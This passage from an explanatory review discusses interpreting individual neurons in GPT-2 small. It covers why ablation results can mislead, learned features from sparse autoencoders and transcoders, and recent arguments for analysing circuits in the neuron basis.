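The same may be true of the usually-on neurons. Balogh reports a cosine of 0.838 between N2123's output weights and the average output direction of the seven. If the two papers processed the weights in comparable ways, at least two thirds of the squared length of that average direction must also lie in directions that the unembedding maps to nearly zero. The seven neurons may therefore have more to do with confidence than with the grammatical properties in their labels, though this would need testing.

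Both papers are single-author preprints based on one corpus of encyclopedia articles, which contain little dialogue or computer code. Balogh has published his code, so other researchers could check the firing rates quickly. Until they do, the ablation results and the link between N2123 and the seven neurons deserve more confidence than the program built around them.

### Why removing one neuron often shows little

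The tiny change in perplexity when Balogh zeroed N2123 doesn't show that the neuron does nothing, because several things can hide a neuron's effect.

Removing a neuron may have little effect because other neurons do the same job. Suppose the model is choosing between two tokens whose logits would be equal, except that three neurons each add 3 to the logit of the correct one. Together they give the correct token a probability of 99.99%. Removing one lowers this to 99.8%, removing two lowers it to 95%, and removing all three lowers it to 50%. Someone who removed each neuron only on its own would conclude that none of them matters.

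Balogh's groups behave a little like this. Zeroing them separately changed perplexity by 0.07, 0.41 and −0.10, a total of 0.38, but zeroing them together raised it by 0.65. Gurnee and colleagues, discussing neurons that respond to the previous token, similarly point out that a model can often compute the same thing by several routes, which makes ablation results harder to interpret.

Later layers can also compensate for a neuron's removal. Suppose a middle-layer neuron adds 1 to the logit of "Tokyo", and a later suppression neuron subtracts 0.6 in response. Removing the first neuron also stops the second from firing, so the logit falls by only 0.4. Gurnee and colleagues think suppression neurons could help explain earlier reports of this self-repair. This can't happen for N2123, which is in layer 11, the last layer, but it could be important for a neuron in layer 4.

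Averaging over many tokens can also hide an effect. If removing a neuron lowers the loss by 0.05 on 80% of tokens and raises it by 0.2 on the other 20%, the average change is zero. Entropy neurons are especially likely to have such mixed effects. Stolfo and colleagues avoided the problem by averaging the absolute change at each token, which would give 0.08 in this example. Balogh reports the net change in perplexity, so N2123 could have noticeable effects in both directions that mostly cancel.

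A neuron may also matter only in rare contexts. If removing it raises the loss by 2 on one token in 10,000, perplexity rises by only 0.02%, even though the model gives each of those tokens less than a seventh of its previous probability. Researchers avoided this problem in the year task by using only sentences in which the relevant neurons should matter. This works well when they have a specific hypothesis about a neuron, but they don't have one for most neurons in layers 4 to 11.

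### The middle layers

Almost none of this causal work concerns individual neurons in layers 4 to 6. The greater-than circuit includes attention heads from layers 5 and 6, but its MLP layers begin at layer 8, and Hanna and colleagues report detailed results for individual neurons only in layer 10. Stolfo and colleagues chose to study only the last layer, where a neuron's effect can't pass through any other layer first. Nandan and colleagues removed neurons from the middle layers, but in whole groups and in retrained copies. None of these studies changed the activation of a single named neuron in layers 4 to 6 of OpenAI's GPT-2 small to test an explanation of it.

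Balogh looked for structure in layers 4 to 6. In the March paper, these were the only layers with neither a group of usually-on neurons opposed to an exception neuron nor a single neuron that singled out slightly nonlinear tokens. He describes their computation as diffuse. The April paper finds nothing comparable to layer 11 in any other layer, including these three, whereas the March paper had found similar structure in layers 0 and 7 to 11.

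The April survey has a serious problem. It measures how much the firing of two neurons overlaps, as the number of tokens on which both fire divided by the number on which at least one does. The table gives the highest overlap in each part of the model:

| Layers | Highest overlap |
|---|---|
| 4 to 6, automatic search | 0.13–0.18 |
| 7 to 9, automatic search | 0.26–0.36 |
| 10, automatic search | 0.384 |
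| 11, automatic search | 0.123 |
| 11, neurons that Balogh had already identified | 0.998 |

The automatic search found less overlap in layer 11 than in any of the middle layers, so it missed the neurons that make layer 11 look special. It could have missed a similar group in layer 5 just as easily. The survey therefore provides little evidence about whether the middle layers have such structure, and a diffuse result could simply mean that the search targeted the wrong pattern.

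## Learned features as a replacement for neurons

After 2023, most researchers who wanted to explain an MLP layer stopped labelling individual neurons and began training a second network to describe the layer's activity as a combination of learned features, which they then label. This is probably a major reason so many middle and late neurons in GPT-2 small still have no tested explanation. Work from 2026 suggests that researchers may have given up on neurons too early, but its main results come from larger models with a different type of neuron.

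### Why researchers moved away from neurons

The argument for the change has four steps:

1. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so no short label fits them.
2. A model's features are directions in activation space, and there are more of them than neurons.
3. Each feature is rarely present, so a network trained to describe activations with only a few directions at a time should find the features.
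4. People and language models can explain these directions better than they can explain neurons.

The theory of superposition holds that models store more features than they have neurons. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) took this as a reason to expect that sparse training could recover the features. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2023) made the full argument in *Towards Monosemanticity* and compared learned features with neurons directly. They concluded that the neuron turns out "not to be a natural unit for human understanding".

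They had also tried to build models whose neurons would be monosemantic from the start. Even when they allowed only one neuron to be active at a time, which rules out superposition, individual neurons still responded to several features. They explain this with a model that has one on-off neuron and four equally common features, A, B, C and D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but splits its probability evenly among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ · ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always splits its probability evenly between two tokens. This lowers the loss to ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favours the polysemantic neuron.

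Automated scores were another reason for replacing neurons with learned features. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) say the choice of learned features is based largely on these scores, and cite comparisons by Paulo and colleagues in which learned features did better than neurons.

Interest in larger models probably also drew researchers away from GPT-2 small, though this is an inference from what they published rather than a reason they gave. Researchers can train a sparse autoencoder on a model of any size, and by 2024 they had done so on some of the most capable models of the time. Anyone who wanted to study those models had little reason to finish labelling a small one from 2019. Some researchers kept labelling neurons in newer models, as Choi and colleagues did for Llama, so the move away from neurons mainly affected GPT-2.

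None of these reasons shows that the neurons in GPT-2 small can't be explained. The argument also has a gap, because a direction can be easy to explain even if the model doesn't use it.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder takes a list of activations x, such as the 3,072 neuron activations of one MLP layer at one token. It converts them into feature activations f and then tries to rebuild x:

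fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

x′ = b + Σ fᵢ dᵢ

loss = ‖x − x′‖² + λ · Σ fᵢ

Here eᵢ is the encoder vector that determines when feature i is active, and dᵢ is the feature's direction, with length 1. The biases b and cᵢ are learned too. The first part of the loss measures how badly the network rebuilds x. The second part, weighted by λ, penalizes the total activation, which pushes most features to zero.

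For example, suppose that a layer has two neurons with activations of 3 and 4, that the biases are zero, and that λ is 0.1. The table compares three ways of describing these activations:

| Features used | Feature activations | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for each neuron | 3 and 4 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| One in the direction (0.6, 0.8) | 5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One in the direction (0.6, 0.8) | 4.95 | 0.0025 | 0.495 | 0.4975 |

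A single feature that combines the two neurons gives a lower loss than a separate feature for each. If the neurons often fire together in this ratio, training will tend to find that feature's direction. The last row also shows that the penalty makes the loss lowest when the feature's activation is slightly too small, so the autoencoder makes small errors even when it has learned exactly the right direction.

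### Features against neurons in a small model

Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion sets of activations, and focused on one with 4,096 features, or eight per neuron.

One of its features responds to Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share rises from 25% where the feature is barely active to 98% where its activation is above 5. When the researchers set the feature to zero, the model got worse at predicting Arabic text. Only one of the 512 neurons had any Arabic in its 20 top-activating texts, and only one of those texts contained it. The neuron with activations most similar to the feature's responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Someone who read the catalogue pages of all 512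 neurons would probably not have learned that the model represents Arabic script.

The researchers chose this feature partly because Arabic is easy for a program to recognise, so they also tested more typical features. One researcher scored 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. He saw examples from the whole range of activation, not just the top. The language model Claude also wrote explanations of features and neurons, then used them to guess which tokens each one makes more likely.

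| Test | Features | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median score from the human reader (above 8 is quite interpretable) | 12 | 0 |
| Claude's accuracy on promoted tokens (guessing gives 50%) | 74% | 58% |

A score of 0 means the reader couldn't suggest what the neuron represents. Claude also predicted activations significantly better for features than for neurons.

This is strong evidence for that model, though the researchers left out 460 of the 4,096 features because they were never or almost never active. It is weaker evidence about GPT-2 small, whose layers have six times as many neurons and whose middle layers pass information to later ones. A page of top texts can also be misleading for a learned feature, as it can for a neuron, because the reader found that his explanations fit strong activations better than weak ones.

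### Transcoders and connections between layers

A sparse autoencoder describes an MLP layer's activations at one point in the model, but it doesn't replace the computation that produced them. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, point out that a typical autoencoder feature combines many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Tracing how a feature before an MLP layer affects one after it can therefore involve an impractical number of neurons.

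A transcoder avoids this by learning to imitate the whole layer:

TC(x) = W_dec · ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc) + b_dec

loss = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ · Σ fᵢ

Here x is the layer's input, and fᵢ is the activation of feature i after the ReLU. TC(x) has the same form as an MLP layer in GPT-2 small, with ReLU in place of GELU, so each transcoder feature has its own input and output weights, as a neuron does. However, there are many more features than neurons, and few features are active at once.

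If a researcher replaces two MLP layers with transcoders, the direct contribution of an earlier feature i to a later feature j at the same token is

contribution = fᵢ · (dᵢ · eⱼ)

where dᵢ is the earlier feature's output weights and eⱼ is the later one's input weights. Only fᵢ depends on the text. The dot product is fixed, so it describes how the two features are connected in general. A similar calculation with the starting token vectors shows which tokens directly activate a feature. For one feature in layer 0 of GPT-2 small, the top tokens were endings of mostly Polish surnames, such as "owsky" and "kowski".

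### What researchers trained on GPT-2 small

OpenAI's sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 small's MLP layers date from December 2023. Dunefsky and colleagues trained a transcoder for every layer, taking about half an hour per layer on one large GPU. They mention a layer 6 feature numbered 21,046, so that transcoder has at least 6.8 times as many features as the layer has neurons. Because each feature has about as many parameters as a neuron, the transcoder is several times the size of the layer it explains. Labeling all of its features would also take much more reading than labeling the layer's neurons.

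The researchers tested each replacement by substituting it for the original MLP layer and recording the change in the model's loss on 3.2 million tokens of OpenWebText. They repeated this for several values of λ, which affects how many features are used per token, because using more features generally gives a better imitation. For GPT-2 small, transcoders did at least as well as autoencoders trained on the layer's output. The researchers chose the learning rate by testing only transcoders, so the comparison may slightly favor them.

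They judged interpretability on another model, Pythia-410M, using the texts that most activated each feature. Of 50 random transcoder features from layer 15, they found 41 interpretable, 8 possibly interpretable and 1 uninterpretable. The figures for an autoencoder trained on the MLP layer's input were 38, 8 and 4. The difference is too small to favour either method, and the comparison did not include neurons.

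The researchers also tried to explain randomly chosen features in layer 8 of GPT-2 small without reading any of the texts that activate them. For feature 355, they chose a strongly activating passage by its number and traced which earlier features contributed. At the token where the feature fired, the contributing features responded to semicolons. At earlier tokens, they responded to an opening bracket, a surname and a year. The researchers guessed that feature 355 fires on semicolons in lists of academic citations, and the texts that activate it most strongly confirmed this.

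The researchers predicted the texts from the feature's connections, which is a better test than reading the top texts and then writing a label. However, they checked the prediction only against strong activations, and their other case studies covered only a few more of the many thousands of features.

### Comparing years with features

Dunefsky and colleagues also returned to the task of comparing years. They took 100 sentences, one for each two-digit start year, and ranked layer 10's neurons and transcoder features by how much their activations varied across the sentences. They then set all but the top k to zero and measured the gap in probability between valid and invalid years.

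When fewer than 24 features or neurons were kept, the transcoder features did better than the same number of neurons. A few features recovered most of the original model's performance, while matching that took many more neurons. Some of the highest-variance features fire on start years in a certain range and raise the logits of later years, which is much easier to describe than the irregular contributions of individual neurons.

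At k = 24, the transcoder's performance dropped sharply. Feature 5315, which was added at that point, raises the logits of all two-digit years about equally, so it doesn't help separate valid years from invalid ones. Removing it improved the result, but the transcoder still didn't fully match the original model.

Feature 5315 shows that high variance doesn't make a feature useful for the task, and the same is true of neurons. The experiment may therefore underestimate how well a few neurons could do. Ranking both neurons and features by their measured effect on the answer would make the comparison fairer.

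### Errors in the replacement

A learned replacement never reproduces the MLP layer exactly. The 4,096 features that Bricken and colleagues studied recovered 79% of the layer's contribution to reducing the loss, so any account based on those features leaves out the other 21%.

Balogh found that zeroing layer 11 of GPT-2 small raised perplexity by 16.9%, so a replacement that recovered 79% of the layer's contribution would still raise it by about 3.3%. That is more than the 2.1% rise from removing the 20 neurons that Balogh thought most important for unusual tokens. An error of this size could therefore hide those neurons' entire effect.

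Researchers can make the error smaller by using more features. An autoencoder with 131,072 features recovered 94.5%, but it had 256 features per neuron. The same ratio would give each layer of GPT-2 small 786,432 features. Bricken and colleagues also expect each further gain to take more features than the last.

Another reply is that some of the error may not matter. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in Gemma 3 4B and trained a single linear map to correct the layer's output. This reproduced the layer's output less accurately than transcoders did, but the model's next-token probabilities more accurately. A replacement can therefore be inaccurate in ways that hardly affect the model's predictions. The result also weakens the case for transcoders, because some of the detail they reproduce doesn't seem to affect predictions.

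### Features from random networks

In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues reported that sparse autoencoders trained on the activations of randomly initialised language models, which have learned nothing, can get explanation scores similar to those for trained models. A good explanation score therefore doesn't show that a feature reflects anything the model learned.

Bricken and colleagues had already tried a version of this test by shuffling the numbers within each of their model's weight matrices. The autoencoder still found many features that responded to a single token, such as "file" or a full stop. This is expected because even a random network usually gives different tokens different activations, and "fires on 'file'" is an easy explanation to write and score. The other features fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of contexts such as computer code, and the researchers couldn't make sense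 of most of them.

The best argument for learned features comes from their effects on the output. An autoencoder is trained on activations, without information about how the rest of the model uses them. If a feature that fires on Arabic text also makes Arabic characters more likely, the autoencoder alone can't have produced that match. For GPT-2 small, an explanation should therefore pass an effect or intervention test before anyone treats it as an account of the model.

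### Features that change with the seed

Training two autoencoders on the same model from different seeds produces partly different features. Shabalin and Piotrowski cite a study by Paulo and Belrose in which most of the features differed, and tested for the same effect by training pairs of transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. They counted a feature as found again if its input and output weights each had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with those of a feature in the other transcoder.

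They also looked for "neuron features", whose input and output weights both closely match those of a single MLP neuron:

| Features in the transcoder | Found again with another seed | Share of these that are neuron features |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 78% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 74% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 67% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 62% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 48% |

The smallest transcoder has 1/32 as many features as the largest but nearly half as many recurring features. For most transcoder sizes, more than half of the recurring features are close copies of neurons. Other features often stayed close to their random starting weights, though this depended on the training method.

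The Arabic feature partly answers this objection. Bricken and colleagues found a very similar feature (a correlation of 0.91) when they retrained both the language model and the autoencoder, so some features that aren't neurons do recur. A feature that doesn't recur may still describe something real, because several sets of directions could describe the same activations about equally well. Similarly, retrained copies of GPT-2 small may divide the same features differently among their neurons.

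### Are many features just neurons?

Shabalin and Piotrowski studied 13 transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and found that neuron features are a minority of features but fire much more often than the others. In late layers of the Gemma 3 models, they made up 6% to 37% of features, depending on model size, but 58% to 83% of feature activations. They were rare in early layers and became common about halfway through the model.

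The researchers also compared how the transcoder and the original layer respond to small changes in their input. The average similarity was about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. It was the same with only the neuron features and about 0.05 with only the other features, so the neuron features account for nearly all of the match.

Neurons also scored about as well as transcoder features on an automated test of monosemanticity that used only the strongest activations. They did noticeably worse when the test included weaker activations.

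Transcoders still find things that no neuron represents on its own. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers chose the best feature and the best neuron, then checked whether the text that most activated each one contained the phrase. The feature passed this test for 75.6% of phrases and the neuron for almost none. They also found features for the colour red that combined two to four polysemantic neurons and had a clearer meaning than any of those neurons.

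If GPT-2 small follows the same pattern, its neuron features should be less common in layers 4 and 5 and become common from about layer 6. Anyone could check this by comparing the weights of each feature in the existing transcoders with the input and output weights of the layer's 3,072 neurons. GPT-2 small has an older type of neuron, so the result could be quite different.

### The case for returning to neurons

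Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons with learned features treated neurons unfairly. Researchers looking for circuits, small sets of components that carry out a task, had often compared the features with an MLP layer's outputs instead of its neuron activations. In GPT-2 small, the outputs would be the 768 numbers that the layer adds to the residual stream, while the layer has 3,072 neuron activations. In Llama 3.1 8B, using neuron activations instead of outputs made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

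The main task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The parents are" and "The parent is". The researchers measured m, the difference between the logits of the correct and incorrect verbs. They then set every neuron outside a chosen circuit C to its average activation and calculated

faithfulness = [m(circuit only) − m(no neurons)] / [m(whole model) − m(no neurons)]

where "no neurons" means that all neurons are at their averages. Completeness uses the same formula, but with the circuit's neurons at their averages and the others left alone. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

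Suppose the whole model's logit for the correct verb is 4 higher than for the incorrect one, and this difference falls to 0 when every neuron is set to its average. If the circuit alone gives a difference of 3.8, its faithfulness is 0.95. If the rest of the model alone gives a difference of 0.2, the circuit's completeness is 0.05.

The researchers chose the neurons using RelP, which estimates a neuron's importance by multiplying the change in its activation between the two versions of a sentence by the slope of m with respect to that activation. Ordinary slopes can be misleading because the model's functions are curved, so RelP treats part of each function as a constant. GPT-2 small uses GELU(z) = z · Φ(z), so the equivalent step would be to hold Φ(z) fixed.

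This helps, for example, when a neuron's input is z = −0.75. Its activation is −0.17, but GELU's ordinary slope there is close to 0, which makes anything that contributed to z seem not to matter. With Φ(z) held at 0.227, the slope is 0.227, and −0.75 × 0.227 gives the correct activation of −0.17.

About 100 neurons were enough to control the model's choice of verb. With about 200, faithfulness and completeness were nearly perfect, and the neuron circuits were as small as those built from autoencoder features. Results for two Gemma 2 models supported the same conclusion. Neurons also have no reconstruction error, because they are part of the original model.

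The researchers then gave Llama questions such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. For this question, they found 257 important neurons and picked out 23 with meaningful labels. They sorted these into six groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. Multiplying a group's activations by a chosen factor changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the Texas group, for example, changed the answer to the capital of another state.

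### Would this work for GPT-2 small?

The method should be easy to adapt to GPT-2 small. Researchers would hold Φ(z), the attention shares and the normalisation constant fixed, and wouldn't need RelP's extra rule for gated neurons. The model can probably also handle simple subject–verb agreement.

It is less clear that the circuits would be as small. Arora and colleagues suggest that gated neurons may let a model store more features while keeping its activations sparse. If so, GPT-2's ungated neurons could be a worse basis for circuits. The year task is somewhat encouraging because ten neurons in layer 10 were enough for an imperfect version of "greater than". But that result covers only one layer and one kind of sentence, and a few transcoder features did better.

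Even a circuit of a few hundred neurons is too large to understand easily, and Arora and colleagues call for better ways to group neurons. Shafran, Geiger and Geva proposed one candidate in 2025, a matrix factorisation of MLP activations. It approximates a table of activations as the product of two smaller tables. One lists combinations of neurons, and the other, which has no negative entries, lists how strongly each combination is present at each token. This method lies between studying neurons and replacing them with learned features, because each feature it learns is a combination of the model's own neurons.

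### Finding important neurons and explaining them

A short list of important neurons may also fail to describe a task as a whole. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, looked for circuits in five Gemma, Llama and Qwen models on six tasks, including addition and science questions. For each example, they took the top 10% of neurons by estimated importance. They kept the neurons that appeared in at least half of a task's examples and measured the effect of setting these to zero. They did the same with attention heads and whole MLP layers. The ranges in the table cover two ways of estimating importance, one of which is RelP.

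| | Neurons | Heads and MLP layers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of an example's circuit that recurs across the task (median) | 3.9–4.5% | 78–89% |
| Extra loss of accuracy from removing the task's own circuit instead of another task's | 27–29 points | 1–5 points |

Neuron circuits are therefore specific to a task, but most of their neurons change from one example to the next. Larger components recur reliably but are needed for almost every task. In Gemma 2 2B, features from sparse autoencoders were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent. The two ways of estimating importance often picked different neurons for the same task, so the choice of method also matters a lot.

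These results are compatible with those of Arora and colleagues. In a model with 230,000 neurons, 10% is 23,000, and 4% of those is about 900 neurons. A core of that size could control a task even if the rest of the circuit varies. The verb sentences also follow fixed templates, so their circuits probably vary less than those for science questions.

Neither paper offers a new way to find out what a neuron means. Arora and colleagues took their labels from descriptions that Choi and colleagues had already written for Llama. According to one label, neuron 8079 of layer 23 fires on "is" in statements about state capitals. Changing only this neuron's activation made the model answer most of the questions with the state instead of its capital. This shows what the neuron does in these questions, but its role in other texts could be different. The explanation also leaves out 234 of the 257 important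 neurons, because the researchers selected only 23 with meaningful labels.

The same procedure would identify neurons in layers 4 to 11 of GPT-2 small that matter for particular tasks. For most of them, the only labels would be users' notes and machine-written descriptions that nobody has tested thoroughly.
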